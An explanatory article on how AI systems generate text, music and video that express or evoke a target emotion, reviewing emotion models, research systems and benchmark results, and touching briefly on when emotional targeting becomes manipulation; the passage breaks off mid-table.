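# Steering emotions with AI-generated text, music and video: how it works, what it does to people, and when it is manipulation

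## What does it mean to steer feelings with generated text, music and video?

Affective generation means using a computer to make content that is meant to express an emotion or influence what people feel. Suppose a charity wants a one-minute film asking for money after a flood. A language model writes the narration, a music model composes the score, and a video model makes the footage, including shots of an invented child. For the first forty seconds, the charity wants viewers to feel pity, so the narrator lists what a family lost over slow piano in a minor key and long grey shots of water. Then it wants them to feel hope, so the narrator describes what a donation buys, the music moves to a major key, and the sun comes out over a rebuilt house.

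Text, speech, music and moving pictures are each a modality, or channel of content. The film relies on emotional coordination, which means making several modalities aim at the same feeling. Psychologists call the resulting match congruence. The film also relies on synchronisation, which means aligning modalities in time, so that the music changes key at the cut to the rebuilt house and not four seconds later. A film can have either without the other. For example, a funeral scene could have cheerful music timed to every cut.

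Coordinating modalities matters because one can change how people read another. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, point out that a picture may look positive by itself but sad once text accompanies it. They describe the aim of generation as content that "expresses or evokes" an intended emotion. These are different aims, since a film can express an emotion without evoking it in viewers.

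### Two ways to describe an emotion

Before a computer can target an emotion, someone has to specify it in a form the computer can use. Engineers have mostly borrowed models from psychology to do this. Dimensional models place every emotion on a few continuous scales, usually valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Discrete models treat emotions as separate, named categories.

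The best-known dimensional model is a circle. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) had 36 students sort 28 words for feelings into eight categories, such as pleasure, arousal, misery and sleepiness. The students then arranged the categories around a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten of the 36 produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. From the sorting, he calculated an angle for each word, with 0° for pure pleasure and 90° for pure arousal. The cosine of the angle is the word's valence, and the sine is its arousal. "Excited", for example, has a valence of about 0.66 and an arousal of about 0.75.

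| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Position on Russell's circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | Pleasant | High | 48.6° |
| Fear | Unpleasant | High | Between 90° and 180° |
| Sadness | Unpleasant | Low | 207.5° |
| Calm | Pleasant | Low | 316.2° |

The boundaries between the words are fuzzy. Of the 36 students, 22 put "afraid" under distress and 11 under arousal. But when Russell repeated the exercise with other students and other methods, each map accounted for 94 or 95 per cent of the variance in the others. The circle fit people's actual feelings less well. When 343 students rated how they had felt so far that day, two dimensions captured 45.8 per cent of the variance. Three more dimensions added only 13.1 percentage points, and Russell attributed much of the remaining variance to the unreliability of one-word questions.

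Two scales, pleasantness and arousal, also miss distinctions that a film-maker would care about. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* places fear, anger and stress in the same unpleasant, high-arousal quarter. Some researchers therefore add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control a person feels, which helps to separate an angry person from a frightened one. *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) tested these scales against a lexicon of about 20,000 English words and phrases. Russell's words roughly kept their old positions, with the largest shifts around 45 degrees. But the three scales were not independent, since people also tend to rate pleasant words as dominant, with a correlation of about 0.49. Because the study measured what words mean and not what people feel, it is stronger evidence against treating the scales as separately adjustable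 in a script than in a musical score.

Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, used evolution to argue that emotions are distinct from one another. He held that each basic emotion evolved to deal with a fundamental task of life and has its own signal, physiology and triggering events. He also held that all of them start quickly, last a short time and arise involuntarily. He acknowledged going beyond the evidence of the day, towards what he thought researchers were likely to find. Engineers usually take six categories from his work: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Nie and Zhan (2022), in *A Review of Affective Generation Models*, list rival schemes with five, eight and ten basic emotions, and the lack of an agreed number is a standing criticism of the approach. Work on images often uses Mikels's list of eight, which divides pleasant emotions into amusement,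 awe, contentment and excitement.

Neither pity nor hope is among Ekman's six emotions, Mikels's eight or Russell's 28 words. The charity's producer would have to translate them, perhaps treating pity as a kind of sadness and hope as a pleasant feeling with a little energy. This loses a good deal, because pity is felt for someone and a point on a plane can't show whom. Developers accept the loss because coordinates are easy to connect to a machine's controls. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* gives the example of EmotionBox, a music generator. Its developers mapped happiness, tension, sadness and calm onto the valence-arousal plane, then steered the output towards each by changing the mode and the density of notes.

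### Recognising an emotion and feeling it

A viewer could recognise that a charity's film is sad without feeling anything. Perceived emotion is the emotion a viewer recognises in the content, and induced emotion is what the viewer feels because of it. Most direct comparisons of the two come from research on music, which Schubert (2013) reviewed in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*.

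People easily confuse recognising an emotion with feeling it, even when a researcher is trying to separate the two. Schubert recounts that Lee, a pioneer of the subject, gathered more than 100 questionnaires from music lovers over more than 25 years to learn whether listeners merely recognised sadness in a piece or became sad themselves. But she asked about recognition last, after two questions about changes of mood, and most respondents didn't realise it was the main question.

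In 2002 the psychologist Gabrielsson described four ways the emotion that music expresses can relate to the emotion a listener feels. They can match, as when sad music makes someone sad. They can be opposite, as when happy music makes someone angry because of what happened the last time it was playing. They can vary without any pattern, so that the same calm piece leaves a listener with different feelings on different days. Or they can be unrelated because one of them is missing. For instance, music cannot reliably express gratitude or jealousy, though people feel both.

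Schubert then compared 19 studies from the following decade that had asked about both emotions in the same format. Listeners often rated their own emotion as equal to or weaker than the emotion in the music. The gap was smaller for music they liked or had chosen. Sometimes the kind of emotion differs too. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners felt less tragic, more romantic and more light-hearted than the sad music sounded to them.

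In ordinary life, perceived and felt emotion tend to go together, because a situation that looks frightening usually frightens people. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)* explains that the two can differ in art. It also reports that in 75 per cent of the relevant studies, people rated music excerpts for perceived emotion and not for felt emotion. A generator trained on such ratings would learn which music people call sad rather than which music makes them sad.

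Induced emotion also depends on who is watching. Wu and colleagues give the example of rain, which may please a farmer and disappoint a child. Raters struggle to agree on labels, too. FI, a collection of emotional photographs from social media, includes only the 25.9 per cent of candidate images that passed a majority vote among raters.

### Moods, opinions and actions

Emotions pass quickly. A mood is weaker, lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular, so a viewer might stay low all evening after forgetting the film. An attitude shift is a change in how far a person says they agree with a position, such as that rich countries should pay for flood defences. Behaviour is what the person does, such as giving money, buying, sharing or voting. None of these guarantees the next. A viewer might cry at a charity appeal but give nothing, or give without crying because the narrator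 made a good argument.

Researchers mostly measure emotions by asking people about them. In the study *Being Moved by Unfamiliar Sad Music Is Associated with High Empathy*, listeners used sliders for words such as "peaceful" and "sad" to rate separately how they felt and how the music sounded. They also filled in a standard mood questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, before and after listening. Another common tool, the Self-Assessment Manikin, uses rows of cartoon figures instead of words to measure valence, arousal and dominance. To detect a change in attitude, researchers ask how far people agree with a statement before and after viewing, or compare viewers with people who saw something else. To measure behaviour, they record choices, such as how much of a payment a participant gives away.

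Bodily measures don't rely on asking people what they feel, but they are hard to interpret. Skin conductance rises with arousal because sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Pupils widen with emotional intensity, and *Emotion Measurements Through the Touch of Materials Surfaces* treats their diameter as a more automatic signal than a spoken report. But a wide pupil could mean either fear or excitement. Pupils also respond to light, which complicates studying a film that goes from grey water to sunshine.

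People's bodily responses and the feelings they report also agree less than one might expect. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) note in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* that many theories give each emotional state its own pattern of bodily activity, but earlier experiments had found little evidence of such a match. They suspected this was partly because researchers had analysed one signal at a time, so they analysed heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and ratings from 51 people together.

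Asking people about their emotions can change those emotions. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a hard mathematics task designed to make them angry or ashamed. Half of the participants reported their emotions during the experiment, and half filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The two groups had qualitatively different cardiovascular responses in the anger condition but did not differ significantly in the shame condition. Using both self-reports and physiological measures is a reasonable compromise. Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, did so with 88 people who watched videos with human-made or AI-made music.

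### Where the idea came from

Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named the field of affective computing in the 1990s. She defined it as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotions, so influencing feelings was one of the field's aims from the start. For a long time, however, most research focused on recognizing emotion in faces, voices and text. Many reviews covered recognition, but hardly any covered generation.

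Nie and Zhan wrote their 2022 review to fill that gap. They describe affective generation as producing messages to influence users' emotional states, and cover work since 2015 on text, speech, music, facial expressions and movement. Almost all of this work dealt with one modality at a time, though a few projects combined two. Sergio and Lee, for example, trained networks on pairs of images and music taken from videos, so that the program could compose music to match the feeling of a picture. Nie and Zhan found "limited effort" on generating several modalities together, and called for immersive environments in which text, music and video complement each other to affect how users feel.

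They wrote that coordination and synchronisation had already been shown to improve both delivery and user satisfaction. But the work they cite is about matching an animated character's gestures to its speech, which is thin support for a claim about scripts, scores and films. They also excluded ethics, hardware and sensors from the review. This is normal in a survey of methods, but it means they called for building environments to affect people's emotions without discussing whether those people would want it. The closest they come is a warning that content designed for typically developing people could have unwanted emotional effects on autistic people.

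Four years later, the literature is still lopsided. Wu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to October 2026, call multimodal affective generation "particularly underrepresented" in earlier reviews. The three main generation tasks in their own survey are emotional speech, supportive conversation, and making or editing images and video, so composing a score to go with a script and its pictures is not among them.

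### Who chooses the feeling

It matters a lot who chooses the target emotion and why. Often the person choosing it is the one who will feel it. *Music evokes vicarious emotions in listeners* notes that people play cheerful music to lift their mood, and a generator lets them request a track for this instead of searching for one. They know what the music is for and can switch it off if it doesn't work. They may also be easier to move, if the smaller gap Schubert found for self-selected music also applies to music people request from a generator.

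Advertisers, charities and political campaigns choose a feeling for somebody else in order to get a sale, a donation or a vote. Viewers of an advertisement usually know that the sender wants something from them, but they may not know which feeling the sender chose, or that a crying child in it is synthetic. Most arguments about manipulation, roughly influence that gets around or exploits a person's capacity to decide, start from cases like this.

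A platform that selects or generates content for its own goals, such as longer viewing time, can influence people's feelings without targeting any particular one. If anxious people watch for longer, a system that maximises viewing time can end up serving content that makes people anxious. The platform can also use what each person skips, replays or finishes to decide what comes next, whereas a charity that buys a minute of television time doesn't learn how individual viewers respond.

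## How do AI systems give words, music and pictures the same emotional tone?

Separate models make the narration, score and footage of the charity's flood film, and each works without the others' output, so their emotional tones may not match. Developers have found three ways to fix this. A language model can plan the mood and send matching instructions to every tool, a music model can compose a score to fit a finished video, or a single model can generate picture and sound together.

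### Planning the mood with a language model

*MoodSmith* (Menon, Wang and Chilton, 2024) describes an early planning system that helps charities make slideshow-style videos for social media. It was built on models much weaker than current ones. The user enters an audience, a problem, an action that would help and a mood. For example, a conservation group might enter "cat owners in New York", "pet cats kill birds", "keep cats indoors" and "calm".

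The language model GPT-4 then writes a script in scenes. Each scene has on-screen text, a description of the picture and a short narrative goal. MoodSmith scores each scene's positivity from 0 to 100, based on the words in its text and picture description. If the ending of a hopeful video seems flat, the user can raise its score from 70 to 90, change its goal from "Describing next steps" to "Imagining a brighter tomorrow", and have GPT-4 rewrite it.

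MoodSmith uses these scores to match the pictures and the music to the mood. For the pictures, it sends GPT-4 the requested mood and the script's average positivity, and GPT-4 proposes three art styles. GPT-4 also rates how calm or excited the mood is and turns the rating into a few words about colour. The suggestions included film noir in black and white for "depressed" and graffiti in deep reds and blacks for "angry". The image generator Stable Diffusion then draws every scene in the style and colours the user picks.

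MoodSmith chooses existing songs from a playlist of TikTok hits rather than composing music. It compares songs using Spotify's values for valence and energy. The target valence is the script's average positivity divided by 100, and the target energy is GPT-4's rating of the mood, from 0 to 1. For a cheerful but calm script, the target might be a valence of 0.8 and an energy of 0.2, and MoodSmith would recommend the songs closest to those values. One user suspected that few tranquil songs become famous on TikTok, so there may not be many close matches for such a script.

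To test the system, Menon and colleagues made 16 videos with the mood controls and 16 without, covering eight moods and two messages. Two annotators watched each video and named the mood of its text, pictures and music, and of the video as a whole. For 37.5 per cent of the mood-controlled videos, at least one annotator picked the intended mood. That is a lenient test, since if both had chosen at random from the nine options (the eight moods and "unclear"), at least one would have picked the intended mood for about 21 per cent of videos.

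The evidence for consistency is better. Annotators gave a video one point for each modality whose mood matched that of the whole video, and half a point if it shared only the valence or the arousal. Videos made with the controls averaged 1.61 out of 3, and those made without them averaged 1.02. Annotators also called the overall mood "unclear" 7 times out of 32 with the controls and 14 times out of 32 without them. However, the videos without controls had songs picked at random, so some of the improvement may come simply from not choosing the music at random.

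Five people with nonprofit experience then each made two videos with the same message but different moods. They rated the pictures' contribution to the mood at 6.2 out of 7, the music's at 5.6 and the text's at 5.2. But they rated the accuracy of the recommended songs at only 4.2. One disliked hearing familiar hits because they distracted from the message. The same person said their "desperate" video didn't convey desperation but did provoke strong feelings.

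Two of the five wanted the mood to change within a video. MoodSmith's averaging makes this difficult, because a script that starts miserable and ends happy has the same average as one that is neutral throughout.

### An illustration: grief turning to relief

In an invented 40-second scene, a ferry has sunk, and Marta believes her brother was on it. For 24 seconds she stands in the hallway with his coat. Then the film cuts to her phone ringing, and she learns that he is alive. A language model could expand "grief turning to relief" into the following plan.

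| Control | Grief (0–24 seconds) | Relief (24–40 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.89 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | −0.46 | −0.69 |
| Narration | "His coat is still on the hook." | "He's asking for his coat." |
| Tempo | 60 beats per minute | 60 beats per minute |
| Mode | Minor | Major |
| Colour | Dim, grey-blue | Brighter, warm yellow |
| Cuts | At 12 seconds | At 24 and 32 seconds |

The coordinates come from the angles for sadness and calm on Russell's circle, with calm standing in for relief, which isn't one of his words. Calm has lower arousal than sadness, and composers usually slow the music to lower arousal, so a planner that followed the coordinates literally would slow it just as the good news arrives. Relief often starts with a rush, so a human editor would probably overrule the planner. Here the tempo stays the same and the change of mode marks the shift to relief.

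Scoring a script word by word can miss its emotion. Neither line of narration contains an obviously sad or happy word, so a program that adds up the emotional values of words would probably rate both as neutral, even though the first line makes the second moving. A planner that works with whole scenes could instead give the four shots positivity scores of 15, 10, 75 and 90. Their average is 47.5, so MoodSmith would search for one song of middling positivity to play over all four. The music tool needs timed instructions to match the change in positivity from shot to shot.

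At 60 beats per minute, a bar of four beats lasts four seconds, so all three cuts fall on the first beat of a bar. A small tempo error would break this alignment. If the music model played at 64 beats per minute, each bar would last 3.75 seconds. The seventh bar, where the major key begins, would then start at 22.5 seconds, a second and a half before Marta hears the good news.

The colours follow convention, and the evidence for them is modest. In *EmoVid*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the brightness and colourfulness of 22,758 clips from films, cartoons and animated stickers. Clips with pleasant emotions were brighter and slightly more colourful, but these effects accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance. Viewers are unlikely to infer from yellow light alone that Marta is relieved, so the phone call has to make that clear, especially since sudden emotional reversals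 are unusual in films. Between consecutive film clips in the study, emotions tended to persist or change to others of the same valence. They typically changed to any particular emotion of the opposite valence less than 8 per cent of the time.

### Composing music for a finished video

A program can analyse existing footage and compose a score to match. *Video Soundtrack Generation by Aligning Emotions and Temporal Boundaries* (Sulun, Viana and Davies, 2025) describes EMSYNC, which was built to do this for any kind of video. It produces MIDI, a digital score that lists each note's pitch, instrument, timing and loudness, so a musician can edit the result.

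Sulun and colleagues trained a music generator on 174,154 pieces of music without any video, because the available collections of videos with MIDI scores held only about a thousand pairs. They then connected the generator to video through emotions and scene cuts, which a program can extract from the pictures and music can follow.

A classifier first estimates how likely the video is to express each of Ekman's six emotions. In *Video-based Music Generation*, the doctoral thesis behind the system, Sulun (2025) describes building the classifier from networks that others had already trained. He left them unchanged and trained only the layers that merge their outputs.

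The music generator, however, takes valence and arousal as its input. To translate, EMSYNC uses the average valence and arousal that people gave each emotion in a 1977 study. It weights these averages by the classifier's probabilities, so the valence of the video is

v = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₆v₆,

where p₁ is the probability of the first emotion and v₁ is its average valence. The same formula gives the arousal. One drawback is that a video the classifier rates as half joy and half sadness comes out close to neutral. EMSYNC can also pick one emotion at random according to the probabilities, which avoids the bland middle but may pick the wrong one. Either way, the generator receives a single pair of values for the whole video, so it would give Marta one mood for all forty seconds.

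EMSYNC handles timing more cleverly. Standard software finds the cuts, and EMSYNC drops any that come less than four seconds after another. Simply inserting a chord at each remaining cut may sound abrupt or fall off the beat, because the generator writes music in order, one event at a time, and the notes before the cut would not lead up to the chord.

Sulun and colleagues solved this by labeling each event in the music with a boundary offset, the time left until the next boundary. If there is a cut at 24 seconds, the offset is 3 seconds at the 21-second mark and half a second at 23.5 seconds. The generator can use this countdown to lead up to the chord.

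The training music had no scene cuts, so the generator counted down to long chords instead, meaning piano or guitar chords with at least three notes that last two beats or more. This taught it how composers approach long chords in real pieces. When EMSYNC scores a video, it replaces the chord times with the times of the cuts. Sulun and colleagues also removed a random fifth of the chord labels during training so that the generator could place long chords away from cuts too. EMSYNC counts a cut as matched if a chord falls within one second of it, so the chord can be placed to suit the rhythm.

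An earlier system, the Controllable Music Transformer, made the music busier when the picture moved faster. Sulun and colleagues listened to its output and found that the constant changes made the beat unsteady and that the connection to the picture was hard to hear. They preferred to match the music to cuts, which are less frequent, so the rhythm can stay steady between them.

In one study, 153 people ranked the soundtracks that EMSYNC and two earlier systems had composed for the same music videos and advertisements. EMSYNC came first on every question. For how well the music matched the advertisements overall, its average rank was 1.62, and the next best system's was 2.12. The gap was smaller for emotion, at 1.74 against 2.05, and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The rankings compare whole systems, so they can't show how much the boundary offsets contributed. They also don't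 compare EMSYNC with a human composer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NarraScore*, tried to make music follow a story whose mood changes, a problem that EMSYNC leaves open. Their system passes one frame per second of video, with a written time stamp, to a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. A small added network converts the model's internal features into a valence and an arousal value for each second. The vision-language model also writes one description of suitable music for the whole video, covering genre, instruments, atmosphere and pace.

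Both go to a music generator. The description keeps the style steady, while the emotion curve adjusts the music from moment to moment. Since the generator works in steps much shorter than a second, NarraScore first fills in the values between seconds and smooths them. It then adds the result, C, to the generator's internal state, h:

h′ = h + γC

The number γ sets how strongly the curve affects the music. It starts at zero, so the generator initially works as it would without the curve, and training then adjusts γ.

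Wen and colleagues trained the curve on films with ratings of what viewers felt. Most video datasets instead label the emotions on actors' faces, and a system that followed those labels would write cheerful music for a smiling murderer. Wen and colleagues say the curve controls narrative tension, but NarraScore has no separate measure of tension. Suppose two people chat at a table with a bomb underneath. The music will become tense only if the system responds to the bomb by lowering valence or raising arousal. Even then, the system can't distinguish dread from anger, because both have low valence and high arousal.

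Ten people rated the results. For following emotional changes in long videos, they gave NarraScore 2.86, compared with 2.66 for a simple pipeline in which one model captions the video and another turns the caption into music. On shorter videos, NarraScore scored 3.11 and the next-best system 3.09. With so few raters, these gaps mean little. A better reason to think the curve helps is that removing it made the generated music less like real soundtracks. The Fréchet audio distance, a statistical measure of the difference, rose from 1.92 to 3.01.

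Marta's phone call needs music that prepares for the cut and changes mood. EMSYNC can do only the first. NarraScore can change the mood but may miss the cut because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, its control is too coarse to match rapid events frame by frame.

### Generating picture and sound together

In joint audio-video generation, one model makes the picture and the sound at the same time. Most of these models use diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to real clips and the model learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. A joint model passes information between the picture and the sound as it removes noise from both, so the image of a closing door and the sound of its slam can shape each other while they are still forming.

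*MM-Diffusion* (2022), an early example, linked two denoising networks in this way. It didn't accept text prompts, so users couldn't ask it for a sad scene. Newer models do, so their designers must decide where the text should enter. *Native Audio-Visual Alignment for Generation* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises two common designs. One processes sound and picture in separate branches and aligns them afterwards, which weakens their influence on each other's fine details. The other puts text, sound and picture into one shared space, which mixes up the scene's meaning with the timing of events. The paper's own model first matches sound to picture and only then uses the text to guide the denoising of both.

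Engineers can build a model that generates video and sound together by extending an existing video model. *JavisDiT++* (2026) starts from a silent video model with 1.3 billion parameters. It is trained first on 780,000 pairs of sounds and captions, then on 330,000 videos with sound and captions, and finally on 25,000 more samples to favor better outputs over worse ones. The evaluation covers quality, consistency and synchrony, but good synchrony scores don't guarantee that the sound and video convey the same emotion.

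The large technology companies sell such models. ByteDance released *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) as a joint audio-visual model. Google's equivalent is Veo, and *GenAV-1.5M* (2026) cites version 3.1 as having native audio, meaning the model makes the sound itself. Researchers can also download smaller joint models, such as *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026), which is built around a 7-billion-parameter generator. *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) lists Alibaba's Wan 2.5 as accepting images and audio as well as text. The same survey notes that generating video from sound is harder than generating sound from video, because one soundtrack fits many videos. For example, a slow piano piece would suit Marta's hallway, a flooded village or an empty school.

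Generating music and video together avoids having to match them afterward, but makes them harder to adjust separately. Sulun and colleagues object that models which generate finished audio merge composition, performance and mixing into one step, so musicians can't edit the parts. The objection applies even more to models that also generate the footage in that step. A producer who wants to change only the last chord can do so in seconds with a MIDI file, but with a joint model she may have to regenerate the whole clip and lose a shot she liked.

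### Controlling the mood of a video

Whichever route a producer takes, the video model must make a street look sad or welcoming. The simplest method is to name the emotion in the prompt. Producers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on clips labelled by emotion. When Qiu and colleagues did this, a classifier recognised the emotion in 48 per cent of text-prompted videos, up from 44 per cent. Neither method gives much control over how strong the emotion is or when it appears.

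*EmoWorld* (Wang, Zhyldyzbekov and colleagues, 2026) gives users three separate controls over the mood of a scene. Atmosphere is the light and colour. Cues are objects with emotional meaning, such as flowers or a barricade. Progression sets when the atmosphere and cues change. EmoWorld works on pictures only and doesn't retrain the video model.

Wang and colleagues started with 649 panoramic images and used an image editor to repaint them with different emotions while keeping the layout. This produced 3,244 pairs of neutral and emotional images across 27 emotions. They fed both images of each pair into the video model and subtracted the neutral image's internal features from the emotional image's. The average difference over all the sadness pairs gives a direction that represents how the model's features change when a scene becomes sad. Adding that direction to the model's features while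 it generates a new video makes the light and colour sadder, and the user decides how much to add.

For the cues, a vision-language model describes what changed between the two images, and EmoWorld adds suitable descriptions to the prompt. These cues also affect the atmosphere, so a user who asked for more storm clouds would also get a darker, gloomier street.

EmoWorld removes the overlap at every denoising step. At each step the video model predicts a velocity, meaning the direction in which to change the noisy video. Let a be the change in velocity that the atmosphere control causes, and s the change that the cues cause. EmoWorld subtracts from s the part that points along a:

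s′ = s − (s·a / a·a) a

In two dimensions, suppose a = (2, 0) and s = (1, 3). Then s·a is 2 and a·a is 4, so EmoWorld subtracts half of a from s, which leaves s′ = (0, 3). The cues no longer push in the direction that the atmosphere control uses. The formula separates the two inside the model's calculations but doesn't guarantee that they are separate on screen. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the subtraction reduced unwanted colour changes in five of seven comparisons.

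To change the emotion, EmoWorld adjusts atmosphere and cues on separate schedules. In one example, a street darkens while a skull replaces a flower box. In another, roses revive while the light stays constant. EmoWorld also blends the direction and strength of each control separately, because simply averaging the start and end settings can weaken the effect halfway through the change. For instance, the average of two perpendicular arrows of length 1 is an arrow about 0.71 long.

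In the first of two studies with people, Wang and colleagues had 54 participants make 1,944 judgments between pairs of videos. Participants knew the intended emotion but not which method had made which video. They preferred videos with atmosphere control to videos from the same prompt without it in 66.0 per cent of judgments. They preferred the version with the separate cue control in 63.2 per cent of judgments about how well the videos showed the requested cues. They preferred EmoWorld to a simpler way of blending emotions in 71.4 per cent of judgments about how clear the transitions were. All three results are well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, though people who know the intended emotion may look for signs of it.

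The other study avoided this problem because its 48 participants didn't know the target emotions. Each described the beginning, middle and end of nine clips in their own emotional words. Wang and colleagues then used CLIP, a model that measures how similar texts and images are, to score how far the words moved from the starting emotion towards the target. EmoWorld averaged 0.059 and a simpler blending method 0.030, and EmoWorld scored higher in eight of nine groups of matched clips. This is the stronger evidence that viewers recognise the change, although it relies on a model's measure of how close each word was to the target. Neither study asked viewers what they felt.

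EmoWorld also barely raises the automatic emotion score of videos that start from an existing image, such as a charity's own photograph. Compared with putting the cues in the prompt, it raised the score from 0.139 to 0.140 for these videos, and from 0.179 to 0.200 for videos made from text.

### Rewarding a model for showing emotion

EmoWorld steers a model while it generates. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EmoReward*, instead change the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model makes videos, other programs score them, and training makes the kinds of video that scored well more likely. Each round has four steps:

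1. A planner turns the prompt into a checklist with a target valence and arousal, facial movements, body language and the moment when the expression should appear. For affection, the face should have raised cheeks and lifted corners of the mouth.
2. The video model makes four videos from the prompt.
3. Seven scoring programs assess each video. They cover facial muscles, similarity to described expressions, body language, the timing of the expression, overall emotion, naturalness of movement and fit with the prompt. EmoReward combines their scores into an emotion reward, then averages this with a general score for video quality.
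4. Training compares each video with the other three and adjusts the model.

The comparison uses each video's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the four rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The advantages are then roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the last two videos more likely and the first two less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change the advantages.

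The difficult part is deciding how far to trust each scoring program. In one of the prompts, a man on a rooftop clamps his hands over his face, so a program that reads facial muscles has nothing to go on. EmoReward therefore calculates the emotion reward as a weighted average:

R = (a₁s₁ + … + a₇s₇) / (a₁ + … + a₇)

Here s₁ is the first program's score and a₁ is its weight, which is the product of three numbers. The first is a fixed starting weight. The second depends on the video and drops to zero when the program has no usable evidence, as with the hidden face. The third comes from an earlier training run. Zheng and colleagues checked how closely each program's scores in that run had tracked a measure of success, then gave more weight in the next run to the programs that tracked it best.

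This memory has less to do with emotion than it may seem, because its measure of success is VideoAlign, a general evaluator of video quality, rather than anyone's judgment of emotion. The program for fit with the prompt received the largest increase, a factor of 1.83, but it partly relies on VideoAlign, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. Three of the seven programs, those for facial muscles, body language and timing, gave the same neutral score of 0.5 throughout the earlier run and so contributed nothing to what the memory learned.

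Zheng and colleagues measured how often a CLIP model rated a video as closer to the intended emotion than to its opposite. The figure for the original video model was 65.5 per cent. Three standard reinforcement learning methods, which rewarded general video quality without rewarding emotion, lowered it to between 60.5 and 62.1 per cent. Adding EmoReward raised it to between 63.2 and 67.4 per cent. Training for quality can therefore make a model worse at expressing emotion, and EmoReward mostly reverses the decline. Its best result is only 1.9 percentage points above the original model, which is within the margin of error.

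People saw a larger difference. Eighteen participants rated videos from 30 prompts as bad, normal or good at conveying the intended emotion. They rated 43.3 per cent of the original model's videos as good, compared with 53.0 per cent after standard reinforcement learning and 60.0 per cent with EmoReward. Standard reinforcement learning also raised the share of bad ratings from 21.9 to 31.5 per cent, while EmoReward reduced it to 15.4 per cent.

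## How reliably does generated content convey or produce the intended emotion?

The EmoWorld and EmoReward papers compare their own methods with only a few alternatives. *EmoTrace-Bench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is broader, testing 12 video models on the same 448 prompts. Each model made one video per prompt, with no picking the best of several, so the 5,376 clips show what a user can expect from a single request. The clips last about five seconds, which is too short to show whether a model can sustain a mood throughout a film.

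### Recognising the emotion in a generated video

The prompts cover the eight emotions on Mikels's list and come in pairs that differ only in the strength of the emotion. In one pair, a woman stands beside a fairground carousel and appears "mildly amused" or "intensely amused". Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that accepts video and sound, to classify the emotion in every clip as absent, weak or strong. They gave the model the intended emotion but not its intended strength.

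| Score | What counts as a success | Worst model | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target emotion | The clip shows the requested emotion | 49.3% | 69.7% | 87.0% |
| Emotion and strength | The clip shows the requested emotion at the requested strength | 29.9% | 45.5% | 55.1% |
| Paired control | Both clips in a pair show the emotion, one weakly and one strongly, as requested | 10.3% | 22.2% | 29.5% |

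Seedance 2.5 scored highest for target emotion, with Veo 3.1 close behind at 84.8 per cent. This measure is lenient because it is easier to confirm that a clip shows fear than to name its emotion without being told what it is, and viewers of a charity film aren't told which emotion to look for.

Paired control is much stricter. Even if both clips always showed the right emotion, a judge guessing their strength at random would pass only a quarter of the pairs. On average, both clips showed the right emotion in 58 per cent of pairs. Among those pairs, the judge saw the requested strengths in about 38 per cent, the same strength in both clips in 59 per cent, and the strengths reversed in 3 per cent. Random guessing would have reversed them in 25 per cent. So the models respond to words such as "mildly" and "intensely", but often too little for the judge to see a difference.

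All 12 models did better on pleasant emotions than on unpleasant ones. Average accuracy was about 86 per cent for contentment and 85 per cent for amusement, but only 60 per cent for fear and 52 per cent for anger. For sadness, the closest of the eight emotions to the charity's pity, accuracy depended heavily on the model, ranging from 37.5 per cent for LongCat-Video to 96.4 per cent for Seedance 2.5.

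To check the automated judge, Gemini, Wang and colleagues had people label 1,120 videos from three of the models. They used 896 of these to develop the judging rules and kept the other 224, all from the third model, for a final test. Two trained annotators agreed on the target emotion in 81.7 per cent of the test videos. Where they agreed, Gemini's label matched theirs 84.7 per cent of the time. This rose to 90.2 per cent after a senior annotator reviewed the human labels without seeing Gemini's. Gemini therefore matches people's labels about as often as people match one another's, at least for these three models.

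The study has two possible conflicts of interest. Google makes both Gemini, which judged the videos, and Veo, one of the 12 models tested. The researchers used a second judge, Qwen, on only one model's videos, so this check can't rule out favouritism across all 12. Four of the eight authors also work on the team behind Kling, another of the models tested, though Kling 3.0 came only sixth for target emotion.

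Results also depend on chance. Wang and colleagues generated all 448 videos with Kling three times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting noise. Overall accuracy stayed between 72.5 and 76.1 per cent, but the judge's answer differed between any two runs for 16 to 20 per cent of prompts. These figures imply that someone who made two versions of each clip and kept the better one would have succeeded with 82 to 84 per cent of prompts. A producer who can tell which version works can therefore do better than the benchmark suggests.

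### Why adding more emotional cues didn't reliably help

Wang and colleagues tested whether a prompt works better when the face, posture, setting, events and lighting all convey the same emotion. They changed which cues the prompt described while keeping the emotion and the basic scene the same. The results below are averages across the 12 models.

| What the prompt described | Right emotion and strength |
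|---|---|
| The emotion by name, such as "intensely amused" | 62% |
| Facial expression | 57% |
| Body language | 40% |
| Facial expression and body language | 64% |
| An event | 21% |
| An event, facial expression and body language | 67% |
| All of the above except the emotion's name, plus the setting, lighting, colour, composition and camera movement | 64% |

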